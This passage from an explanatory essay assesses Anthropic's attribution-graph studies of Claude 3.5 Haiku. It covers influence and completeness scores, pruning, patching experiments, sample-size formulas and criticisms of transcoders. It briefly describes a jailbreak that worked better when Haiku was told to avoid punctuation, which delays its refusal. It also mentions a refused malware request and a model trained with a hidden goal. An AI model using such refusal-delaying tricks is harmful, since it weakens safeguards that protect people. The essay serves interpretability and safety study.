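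Ameisen and colleagues accept some features that only loosely match a supernode's label. In an 18L graph about Michael Jordan's sport, the Michael Jordan supernode includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on the name. They kept it because it does respond to the name, which is what matters on that prompt. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much of the path relies on such features. Readers can use the interface to regroup the nodes without the doubtful ones and see whether the connection is still strong.

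Comparing two graphs can also help. Lindsey and colleagues analyzed the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and in that graph "California" replaces "Texas" and "say Sacramento" replaces "say Austin". If "say a capital" is a good label, we would expect some of the features with that label to appear in both graphs.

If they don't appear, it's weak evidence against the label. Lindsey and colleagues studied prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and grouped 27 features as multilingual. Twenty of these were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs, so a feature can be active and still be missing from a pruned graph. Features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve.

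### Following the edges and looking for rival paths

The next step is to follow the edges from "Dallas" to "Texas" and on to "Austin". "Texas" and "say a capital" each reach the output both directly and through "say Austin". Direct positive edges also run from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features. These edges are the shortcut, and Lindsey and colleagues mention them. They compare the arrangement to a coherent feedforward loop, a common pattern in biology in which one element affects another both directly and through an intermediate, with both effects in the same direction.

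A graph has a great many paths, so we learn little from the existence of a two-step path unless we also know how strong it is compared with the alternatives.

The sign of each edge also matters. Late in the Dallas graph, one feature is active when "Austin" is the likely next token but lowers the score of "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues often find such features and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence. From the example texts alone, this feature would look like another "say Austin" feature, but the list of tokens it promotes and suppresses shows the difference. Two negative edges in a row can have a positive effect. In the English version of the "small" prompt, features for an English quotation mark suppress other features that suppress "large", which makes "large" more likely.

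Some arrows in the simplified diagrams don't correspond to any edges in the graph. In the diagrams for the "small" prompts, dotted lines represent effects that work by changing which tokens attention heads attend to. The graph holds these attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't include those effects.

On some prompts, this omission means that even an accurate graph leaves out the main step. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the "B" in the prompt, but doesn't show how Haiku picked out 1945 as correct.

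Error nodes are the last thing to look for. If "Texas" gets most of its input from error nodes, its link to "Dallas" is only a small part of the explanation, even if "Dallas" is its strongest labeled source. In one extreme case, Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malware. Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

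### Measuring influence

To compare paths of different lengths, Ameisen and colleagues use each node's influence on the output, which their program also uses for pruning. As before, $A$ is the matrix of input shares, and $B = (I - A)^{-1} - I$ sums the strengths of all paths.

Here is an example with made-up numbers. The graph has a "Dallas" token, one error node, a "Texas" feature and an "Austin" output. "Texas" receives an edge of 3 from "Dallas" and −1 from the error node. Without the sign, these are 0.75 and 0.25 of its input. "Austin" receives 4 from "Texas", 2 from "Dallas" and 2 from the error node, so the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. With rows for targets and columns for sources, both in the order Dallas, error, Texas, Austin, the matrices are

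$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.75 & 0.25 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.75 & 0.25 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.625 & 0.375 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom row of $B$ contains the influence of each node on "Austin". For "Dallas", the direct edge contributes 0.25 and the path through "Texas" contributes 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, for a total of 0.625. For the error node, the direct edge contributes 0.25 and the path through "Texas" contributes 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, for a total of 0.375. So in this example, the path through "Texas" carries 60% of the influence of "Dallas" on "Austin".

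Influence has no sign because the calculation starts from absolute values. A feature that lowers the score of "Austin" could still have a high influence. The reader has to check the original edges to find out whether a node raises or lowers that score.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph runs through features and how much comes from errors. The replacement score is the total influence of the prompt's tokens on the output. Every path traced backward from the output ends at a token or an error node, because only those nodes have no inputs. The influences of the tokens and the errors therefore add up to 1. In the example, the replacement score is 0.625, and the remaining 0.375 comes from the error node.

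The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each feature and output, it takes the share of input that doesn't come from error nodes, and averages these shares with more weight on the more influential nodes:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1 - \varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t I_t}.$$

Here $t$ runs over the features and outputs, $\varepsilon_t$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from errors, and $I_t$ is the influence of $t$. An output counts with its probability, which is 1 in the example. "Texas" has an influence of 0.5, and both "Texas" and "Austin" get 0.75 of their input from nodes other than errors. The score is

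$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.75 + 1 \times 0.75}{0.5 + 1} = 0.75.$$

The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because errors accumulate along a path. If 80% of the input at every step comes from features or tokens, completeness is 0.8 no matter how long the paths are. But a path with two steps keeps 0.64 of its strength, and a path with four keeps 0.41.

The two scores can differ a lot. For the 18L prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the graph made with a cross-layer transcoder has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, the completeness score is similar, at 0.78, but the replacement score is only 0.37. Per-layer transcoders tend to produce longer paths, so there are more steps where errors can enter. Anyone comparing two graphs should therefore check that both numbers are the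 same kind of score.

Neither score measures mechanistic faithfulness, so even a graph that scores 1 on both could show the wrong mechanism.

### What pruning does to the scores

Pruning makes a graph easier to read but leaves out part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues show how much it leaves out for a prompt given to the 18L model, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". The pruning threshold is roughly the share of total influence that the remaining nodes account for. The researchers count the removed nodes as errors when they calculate a pruned graph's completeness.

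| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 removes 181 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.17. Cutting it from 55 to 27 removes only 28 nodes but lowers completeness by another 0.12, so the average loss per node is over four times as large. The default is a reasonable compromise for reading, but a reader who wants to rule out a rival path should use the largest graph available, since many weak nodes can add up to a path that matters.

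Anyone can run the same calculation on the published file for a Haiku graph, but the result won't be the original graph's score, because the file leaves out the pruned nodes and edges. If a program divides each remaining edge by the total of the remaining edges, all the shares change. The small example shows how far off the result can be.

| Change to the example graph | Replacement score |
|---|---|
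| None | 0.625 |
| Remove "Texas" and count it as an error | 0.25 |
| Remove "Texas" and rescale the remaining edges | 0.5 |
| Remove the edge from the error node to "Texas" and rescale | 0.75 |

So a recalculated score can be too low or too high, depending on what the researchers removed. In the Haiku case studies, the extra round of pruning and the merged error nodes distort the score further.

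The scores for 18L aren't a good substitute either. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7% for their largest Haiku transcoder, compared with about 11.5% for their largest 18L transcoder.

Comparing two individual edges into the same target is safer, because rescaling divides both by the same number and so doesn't change their ratio. If the edge from "Texas" to "Austin" is twice as large as the edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" in the file, it was also twice as large before pruning. Such comparisons don't work for supernodes that may have lost members, or for a node's total influence over many paths.

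### Whether outsiders can still query Haiku

Some claims about Haiku have testable implications for its answers, and for over a year anyone could check them by asking the model. By late 2026, Haiku was no longer available on the main public platforms. After Anthropic retired it in February, existing customers could still use it through other companies for a few months. AWS's *Model lifecycle* gives 19 June 2026 as its end date on Amazon Bedrock, in three US regions. After that date, requests fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the model's provider. Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* gives 5 July 2026 as the shutdown date on Google Cloud. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which lists models with scheduled or recent end dates, no longer includes Claude 3.5 Haiku.

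This could change, since Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. It lists the loss to researchers among the downsides of retiring models. It has already made one exception, for the larger Claude Opus 3, which it kept accessible to paying users after retiring it in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*.

Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic recommends to developers as a replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku, cannot replace it for checking claims about the older model, because it is a different model and could give the same answers for different reasons. Now that Claude 3.5 Haiku has been shut down, tests on outputs are mainly useful for judging results that someone collected earlier.

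### Which claims predict something visible

The case studies differ in how much they imply about Haiku's answers. For several of them, the table lists what an outsider could have seen and what the answers do not settle.

| Case study | Visible in the outputs | Not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing Dallas | Haiku answers "Austin" | Whether it goes through "Texas" |
| Adding 36 and 59 | Haiku says it added the ones and carried the 1 | Whether it calculated the sum that way |
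| Computing cos(23423) with a suggested answer | The written reasoning ends at the suggested answer | Which features work backward from it |
| Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan | Haiku apologizes for not knowing Batkin's sport, and says "Basketball" for Jordan | Whether known names suppress "can't answer" features |
| Naming a researcher's paper | Haiku gives Andrej Karpathy a paper he didn't write, but says it can't name one by Josh Batson | Whether recognizing Karpathy's name caused the mistake |
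| Writing a rhyming couplet | The second line rhymes | Whether Haiku chose the rhyme in advance |

The cosine case makes the best test because the graph's explanation predicts how Haiku's answer will change with the user's suggestion. The user asks Haiku to work out a problem that involves multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and says they got 4 by hand. According to the graph, Haiku divides 4 by 5 and presents the result, 0.8, as the cosine. If this is right, Haiku should write 0.6 as the cosine when the user suggests 3 instead.

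Lindsey and colleagues ran a test of this kind by varying the suggested answer, and Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the suggestion. On a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can actually calculate, it always got the right answer whatever the user suggested. This is good evidence that the hint determined Haiku's reasoning on the first problem but not on the second. The test doesn't confirm the particular features in the graph, since any mechanism that works backward from the hint would produce the same results.

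When asked how it adds numbers, Haiku describes the method children learn at school, but the graph shows parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. Haiku's explanation conflicts with its real method only if the graph is right, so the explanation can't be evidence for the graph.

An outsider could extend the published examples about names by asking Haiku about many more people, some famous and some invented. If the hypothesis is right, Haiku will give more wrong answers about people whose names it recognizes but whose work it doesn't know well. That result would show that familiarity matters, but a model could use familiarity in many ways.

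Lindsey and colleagues also derived a prediction from a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Haiku began to comply, then refused at the start of its second sentence. The graph indicated that features for the start of a new sentence had helped trigger the refusal, which suggested that a response without punctuation might delay it. When the researchers told Haiku not to use punctuation, the jailbreak became somewhat more effective. But their interventions indicated that the key mechanism worked through attention patterns and wasn't in the graph. A graph can therefore lead to a correct prediction about outputs even when it omits the most important step.

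### Why a correct "Austin" proves little

Haiku could complete the Dallas prompt in at least three ways. It could go through Texas, it could associate Dallas directly with Austin, or it could have memorized a similar sentence. All three lead to "Austin". In terms of probability, evidence should shift our belief from one hypothesis to another in proportion to

$$\frac{P(\text{Austin} \mid \text{two steps})}{P(\text{Austin} \mid \text{shortcut})}.$$

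Both probabilities are close to 1, so their ratio is too, and the correct answer barely helps us distinguish the hypotheses. A thousand correct answers to the same question help no more than one.

Varying the question is more useful. A tester could take a hundred small towns and ask the model which state each town is in, what the capital of that state is, and, in a combined question that names only the town, what the capital of the town's state is. The model is unlikely to have memorized sentences that answer the combined question for many small towns. If it usually answered that question correctly when it knew both facts, and usually failed when it didn't know one of them, that would support two-step reasoning in general.

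It still wouldn't settle the Dallas case. Texts often mention Dallas together with Austin, so a direct association is much more plausible there than for a small town. Lindsey and colleagues claim that Haiku uses both routes on this prompt, so no answer to the prompt could contradict them. In the relevant experiments, researchers change the "Texas" features inside the model and check whether the answer "Austin" changes too.

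The format of the question also matters. The Dallas prompt is an unfinished sentence, while users of Anthropic's Messages API send messages to an assistant, and Haiku can respond very differently in these two settings. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it made up an answer, pickleball. Asked about the same person in a conversation, it apologized and said it had no definitive record of him. A test that uses a different format from the graph's prompt may therefore activate a different circuit.

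### How many answers to collect

Some claims concern the probability of an answer, for example that a change in wording makes a refusal more likely. If the interface doesn't return probabilities, the tester has to estimate them by asking the same question many times. For an answer with true probability $p$, the number of samples needed for a margin of error $m$ at 95% confidence is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p\,(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

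The number of answers required is largest when $p = 0.5$. In that case, a margin of 10 percentage points requires 97 answers, 5 points requires 385, and 1 point requires 9,604. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers.

Lindsey and colleagues used 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often a line of poetry would end in a given word. The margin of error is at most 4.4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect large effects. In another case study, they drew 50 samples from a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden goal, and 42% told the user to call 9-1-1. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 28% to 56%.

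Comparing two versions of a prompt requires more answers, because both estimates are uncertain. A tester needs roughly 385 answers to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%.

If a rare answer has a probability of 5%, you need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If an answer never appears in $n$ samples, its probability is probably below $3/n$. For example, a model that never refuses in 50 attempts could still have a refusal rate of almost 6%.

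These formulas assume that the samples are independent and drawn from the model's own probabilities. The second assumption depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so an answer with a probability of 51% might appear in all 500 samples. At a temperature of 1, tokens appear about as often as the model's probabilities imply. Anyone judging an old Haiku test should therefore check the temperature as well as the number of samples and the exact prompt. People running new tests on current Claude models are losing the choice of temperature, because Anthropic removed the setting from the API version of 21 October 2026.

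## Judging the experiments and measurements Anthropic reported

Only Anthropic could test whether Haiku works as its public graphs suggest. Anthropic's researchers changed features inside the model and recorded the effects, and they measured how closely their transcoders imitate the original models. Readers have to trust that the researchers ran the experiments as described and reported the numbers correctly. They can judge the interpretation for themselves, because the papers describe the method in enough detail to work out how each result would have looked if the researchers' claim were false.

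### Constrained patching step by step

A CLT feature is awkward to change because it writes to the MLP outputs of many layers. Changing it at one layer would miss most of its effect. Adding the change at every layer while the model runs could count the effect twice. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and layer 3's output partly depends on layer 2's. Changing layer 2's output also changes layer 3's, and adding the feature's contribution at layer 3 changes it again.

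Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a technique they call constrained patching:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, attention patterns and feature activations.
2. Choose a feature $s$, a steering factor $M$, and a range of layers. The last layer in the range is the intervention layer.
3. At each layer in the range, replace what the feature wrote with $M$ times as much.
4. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these new values and run the rest of the model. Later MLP layers compute as usual, while attention patterns stay as recorded.
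5. Compare the later features and the output with those of the first run.

In step 3, the new MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M-1)\, a_s\, W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}.$$

Setting $M = 0$ removes the feature. Setting $M = -1$, as the researchers often do, reverses its original effect, so the change is twice as large as removing it.

The patching is called "constrained" because no MLP layer inside the range can respond to the change. The researchers also describe iterative patching, in which features inside the range can respond. This captures more of the change's effects, but it requires repeatedly encoding and decoding the features, and the errors can cascade.

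The choice of intervention layer affects the result, and no single choice shows a feature's whole effect. In the 18L acronym example, the "Analytics" features promote "DAG" mostly through other features in layer 13 and beyond. If the patched range of layers ends too early, the patch misses some of the "Analytics" features' output. If the range extends past the later features, their outputs are already fixed and can't pass the change on. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as they extended the range.

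### Effects that are confirmed by construction

In the earlier numerical example, feature $s$ has an edge of 3.0 to feature $t$ at layer 3. If we remove $s$ with a patch covering layers 1 and 2, we subtract what $s$ wrote at those layers, and nothing else that $t$ reads can change. So the pre-activation of $t$ falls by exactly 3.0, enough to switch $t$ off.

This result had to happen whether or not the graph was right about how the model normally behaves, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction. In the unconstrained model, losing $s$ might change the layer-2 MLP's output in a way that keeps $t$ active. The patch prevents this by holding that output fixed.

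Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm direct effects between features. Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C makes a certain word more likely. When the researchers inhibit A, B is almost certain to fall, so the experiment mainly tests whether C and the word's probability fall too. Lindsey and colleagues give two reasons why they might not. Mechanisms missing from the graph could overwhelm the effect, or the indirect path might not exist in the original model.

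Lindsey and colleagues treat effects on the model's output as the most important evidence, because outputs are easy to interpret and don't have this problem. But Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed during their interventions, so their results leave out any effect the change would have had on attention, even when they measure the output.

The public Haiku graphs don't show layers, so a reader often can't tell which of the reported changes were automatic. It is safest to give little weight to the first step in a chain and look at what happened at the end.

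### Replacing Texas with California

For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited each group of features in turn by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their original values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas". So the paths from "Dallas" and "capital" to "say Austin" are largely separate, as in the graph.

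The weakening of "Texas" could be automatic. Even the weakening of "say Austin" is ambiguous, because the graph also has direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin" features. Haiku's answers are more informative. With "Dallas" inhibited, it named the capitals of other states, which suggests that the inhibition removed information about which state was meant but not about what kind of answer to give. With "say a capital" inhibited, it gave completions that weren't capitals.

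On the Dallas prompt, the researchers then inhibited the Texas features and activated the California features from the Oakland graph, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Substituting other places also worked, although those that weren't US states sometimes required stronger activation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the circuit.

The best evidence for the two-step claim is that Haiku answered "Sacramento" when the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features. This shouldn't have happened if Haiku had relied only on a memorized sentence or a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Haiku also stopped naming capitals when the researchers inhibited the "say a capital" features and left the state features alone, which counts against the possibility that the California features promote "Sacramento" whatever the question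 is.

The swap supports the claim that Haiku has a two-step route through Texas and that this route can control the answer, but it doesn't show how much Haiku normally relies on it. The researchers pushed the Texas features below zero and chose how strongly to activate the California ones. With a strong enough push, the state features could determine the answer even if the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" usually contributed more.

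### Changing the digits in 36+59

Ameisen and colleagues tested the size and last-digit paths in Haiku's graph for 36+59 by setting groups of features to the negative of their original values. Suppressing either the feature for numbers ending in 6 ("\_6") or the feature for numbers ending in 9 ("\_9") weakened the whole last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. Suppressing the features for approximate size ("~30" and "~59") did the reverse.

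Haiku's answers were harder to explain. With "\_6" suppressed, it confidently answered 98 instead of 95. A simple explanation is that the size path still indicated a number in the nineties, while the last-digit path added 9 to itself, giving 18 and therefore a last digit of 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing "\_9" should make Haiku add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues report this mismatch and warn readers to be skeptical of such arithmetic explanations.

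One success in two attempts is weak evidence for the simple explanation. Suppose each intervention had merely replaced the last digit with one of the nine wrong digits at random. The chance that at least one of the two predictions came true would still be

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^2 \approx 0.21.$$

Both answers support the more modest claim that separate paths handle size and last digit, since the tens digit stayed the same and the last digit changed. We can accept this claim without knowing exactly what the last-digit path does when a researcher breaks it.

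Suppressing features later in the circuit had broader effects. Haiku's predictions spread over a range of about 5 with the "\_6 + \_9" features suppressed, and more widely with the features for sums ending in 95 suppressed. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the remaining "about 92" features may account for the wider spread.

A related experiment gives better support for the last-digit path. In the *Polymer* citation, the "\_6 + \_9" feature helps Haiku predict the year 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with a feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, Haiku predicted 1998. The last digit is what we'd expect, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. They also found that suppressing the original feature changed the year mainly through later features for sums and outputs, with only a weak direct effect, so the experiment tested several steps of the graph.

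Whether Haiku really contains a lookup table for digits is harder to say. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a single feature can't recognize a general sum in one step. Before its threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers separately computes something of the form $h(a,b) = p(a) + q(b) + c$. It follows that

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4).$$

If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left exceed the threshold. At least one term on the right must then exceed it too, so the feature is also active for a sum of 4 or 6. To avoid this, the model needs an intermediate step, which the lookup features provide.

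But the same constraint applies to the CLT, so it would need such features even if the original model used a different kind of intermediate step. In the August 2025 joint review, Lindsey and colleagues from Anthropic and other organizations describe evidence that transformers represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for addition don't recover this structure, and the reviewers say transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures into many separate features. The digit experiments don't settle whether the model uses a helix, because changing a piece of a helix could also change the last digit. The reviewers also describe graphs as "execution traces", meaning that a graph can show how a model computed one sum but doesn't directly give a general method for adding numbers.

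### What the fidelity figures measure

Most of the published measurements of how well the method works concern 18L.

| Measurement | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement model and original have the same top token | 18L | 50% of filtered prompts |
| Reconstruction error | 18L | About 11.5%, with 88 active features per token |
| Reconstruction error | Haiku | 21.7%, with 235 active features per token |
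| Rank correlation between graph influence and the effect of removing a feature | Not named, probably 18L | 0.72 on 20 prompts |
| Agreement on the effects of a change, one layer later | 18L | Cosine similarity of about 0.8, normalized squared error of about 0.4 |

The 50% figure is for the full replacement model, not the local one. Ameisen and colleagues measured it only on tokens that 18L predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This excludes easy tokens that could have inflated the figure. The figure isn't the probability that a graph is right, because a graph can describe the mechanism correctly or incorrectly whether or not the full replacement model's token matches.

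The reconstruction errors are averages over layers, so they don't measure how well the CLT did on any particular prompt. Haiku's CLT has a larger error than 18L's, even though it uses more than two and a half times as many active features per token, so 18L's other scores may not hold for Haiku.

#### The correlation of 0.72

The researchers removed each feature in a graph from the model and recorded how much the later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence scores calculated from the graph was 0.72, on a scale where 1 means that the graph ranked every pair of features correctly, from the weakest effect to the strongest, and 0 means that the two rankings were unrelated. This makes the graphs a useful guide to which features affect each other most.

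Three aspects of the test limit what can be concluded from this number. The comparison ignores signs, because influence has none and the researchers took the absolute value of the measured changes. A graph could therefore score well even if it swapped excitation and inhibition. The sample was only 20 prompts. Each patch covered the feature's own layer and the next two, a range the researchers call arbitrary. Direct effects on features in those two later layers are largely automatic, so some of the agreement may come from the method itself.

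Ameisen and colleagues also compared three ways of predicting how much removing a feature would change the model's output. The influence score, which includes indirect paths, predicted this best, followed by the direct edge to the output and then the feature's activation. This is good evidence that tracing paths through the graph adds information.

#### Agreement further downstream

In another test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in 18L, then compared the resulting changes in their activations. They changed earlier features, pushed the residual stream along feature encoder vectors, or pushed it in random directions. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees between the two changes. If two changes have equal size and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared difference between them is

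$$1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$$

times the squared size of either one. The two published figures are therefore about what we'd expect if the changes were similar in size and differed mainly in direction.

The errors compound over later layers. The directions of the effects diverge gradually, while their sizes can become completely wrong. The researchers suspect this is because the local model keeps normalization fixed. Larger transcoders didn't solve the problem, and the largest ones did slightly worse on direction and also worse on size. Per-layer transcoders had similar problems with direction.

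In the Haiku case studies, effects several steps from the change are the most informative, but they are also where the local replacement model was least reliable in the tests on 18L. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level but have substantial room for improvement. The successful Haiku experiments fit this conclusion, since most of them test whether groups of features or answers change in the expected direction. Such a test can support the claim that Texas features help produce "Austin", but not a precise edge weight between two distant features.

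### Choices the researchers made

The researchers had several choices to make in each experiment, and some of them could make a result look stronger.

Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of steering strength as somewhat ad hoc. Setting a feature to zero often changed the output too little, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original value instead. In 18L, multiplying the single "say \_A" feature by −1 had only a minor effect on "DAG", but multiplying it by −5 had a clear effect. They attribute the difference from the "say D\_" group partly to size, since that group contains six features. In Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues had to inject synonym features at six times their normal activation to make the model give synonyms instead of antonyms in three languages.

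A strong push can be justified if a mechanism consists of many features and the researchers found only some of them, because they may need to push those harder to make up for the rest. But it is then hard to say what would count as failure, since the researchers can always respond to a weak effect by pushing harder. Strong pushes can also put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce.

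Readers can check for general damage by looking at whether the effect was specific. General damage would probably have weakened many unrelated features and made Haiku produce nonsense. When the researchers inhibited "Dallas", the "say a capital" features stayed active and Haiku still named state capitals, so general damage is an unlikely explanation.

The researchers typically tried several intervention layers and used the one with the largest effect. If the measurements are noisy, picking the largest will tend to overstate the effect, so the reported sizes are best read as the largest effects the researchers could find. It would be harder to get the right answer by choosing layers this way, because a large drop in the probability of "Austin" doesn't determine which word replaces it.

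The researchers also used judgment when they grouped features into supernodes. An experiment on a group of ten features could succeed even if only three matched the group's label, because the researchers changed all ten at once. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their validation is "very coarse", partly for this reason.

#### Selection of cases

The largest uncertainty is about the prompts Anthropic didn't publish. The published cases come from the quarter or so of prompts that gave satisfying insight, and Lindsey and colleagues call them a biased sample. Each published result is still evidence about its own prompt. The Sacramento result, for example, is evidence about the Dallas prompt. But we can't use the success rate of the published experiments to estimate how often a new Haiku graph would pass the same tests.

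A mechanism may be less common than a case study's main example suggests. For instance, the researchers found features for planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined.

Selection matters even more if someone uses the method to show that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues warn of a significant chance of missing a dangerous mechanism, so failing to find one should only slightly reduce our concern.

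#### Safeguards

Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and supernodes before measuring the effects of interventions. This was important because otherwise they could have moved a feature that didn't respond into another group and made the results look cleaner. They also tried to decide which cases to study before running the validation experiments, which should have made it harder to choose cases by whether the experiments worked.

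These precautions didn't include choosing the steering strengths or intervention layers in advance. Lindsey and colleagues also say they didn't preregister hypotheses or make a blinded comparison when judging whether the mechanisms had surprised them. In a stricter test, one group could write down the expected result of each intervention, and another could run the interventions without knowing the predictions.

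Both papers thank the same 35 people for comments on an early version. The list includes some Anthropic employees and well-known outside researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, Yonatan Belinkov and Neel Nanda. It also includes Yaniv Nikankin, whose earlier work on arithmetic the addition study builds on. They could have caught unclear claims, faulty reasoning and missing references, but the acknowledgments credit them with reviewing the manuscript, not with rerunning the experiments or agreeing with the conclusions.

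The published results don't appear to be only successes, which is somewhat reassuring. Ameisen and colleagues reported the 91 figure as well as the 98, though they could have left it out. They also reported that agreement between the models gets worse with distance, which weakens their own case. Readers still have to trust them about what they left out.

### Frozen attention and the July 2025 extension

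The original graphs freeze attention, so they left out the main step when Haiku chose option B, 1945, as the year World War II ended. Ameisen and colleagues investigated further by hand and found three features that were active on the correct option. They showed through interventions that these features were crucial to the answer, but their explanation of how attention used them involved a lot of guesswork.

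Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, offered a way to fill this gap. An attention head gives each earlier position a score and then converts the scores into an attention pattern. The score depends on the residual stream at two positions: the query, which is looking for information, and the key, which might supply it. In a standard attention layer, it is

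$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k,$$

where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the streams at the two positions and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix for that head. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is also a sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i^{q}\, a_j^{k}\, \left( v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j \right) + \text{bias and error terms}.$$

Here $a_i^q$ and $a_j^k$ are activations at the query and key positions, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' vectors. Each term, which the researchers call a QK attribution, shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. They also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge, so they can find the heads that matter and then see why those heads attended to the positions they did.

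For the World War II question, the important attention heads tended to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, and more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested this by weakening these features on option B and adding them to option A or C. They report that the experiments supported the mechanism, which confirms much of what they had guessed in March. How Haiku worked out that 1945 was correct remains partly unknown, because error nodes hid the information coming from other tokens.

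The new method also gave a result the researchers didn't expect. When they asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, they found that some attention heads respond to a match between the color and the fruit, and others to a mismatch. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads changed Haiku's answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected Haiku to recall the banana's color first and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

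Another experiment suggests that freezing attention during an intervention can make a mechanism look more essential than it is. Haiku completes a passage about visiting Aunt Sally by repeating her name. To stop it from doing so, Kamath and colleagues had to change roughly 3–10% of the model's attention heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they had to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that other heads normally compensate when some stop working.

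The extension explains a head's score for one position, but the head's attention to that position also depends on its scores for other positions. For example, with scores of 3, 1 and 1, the first position gets about 79% of the attention. If the second score rises to 3, the first position's share falls to about 47%, although its own score hasn't changed. The researchers can look for this competition by hand but can't yet find it automatically.

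They also had to replace the original design's transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which break the residual stream itself into features. This made it possible to separate the contributions of individual attention heads, but the effects passing through MLP layers are no longer linear. The new graphs are therefore of a different kind and don't fill in the missing steps in the Haiku graphs published in March.

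### Criticism of the method

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tested CLTs on a task whose mechanism was already partly known. The researchers trained a CLT on the small open model GPT-2 and studied the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next number should be greater than 11. Earlier research had found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones, depending on the starting year.

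The CLT had 79 active features per token and 59% token accuracy, which the researchers consider consistent with Anthropic's results. Some of its features were relevant, but the results were less clean than in the earlier research. One of the most influential features promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another affected the output only when the starting year ended in 11. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, which has no obvious use in this task.

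Goodfire still regards the experiment as support for CLTs, and some of the messy results may have come from its method, which chose features from one prompt and measured each feature's effect on the output in isolation. But the results fit the concern in the joint review that a transcoder can break one general mechanism into many narrow features. So when a Haiku graph shows a feature for a particular case, that isn't good evidence that the model itself handles the case separately.

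Chris Olah, one of the authors of both Anthropic papers, constructed a clearer failure. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, started with a small network that computes the absolute value of each input number:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

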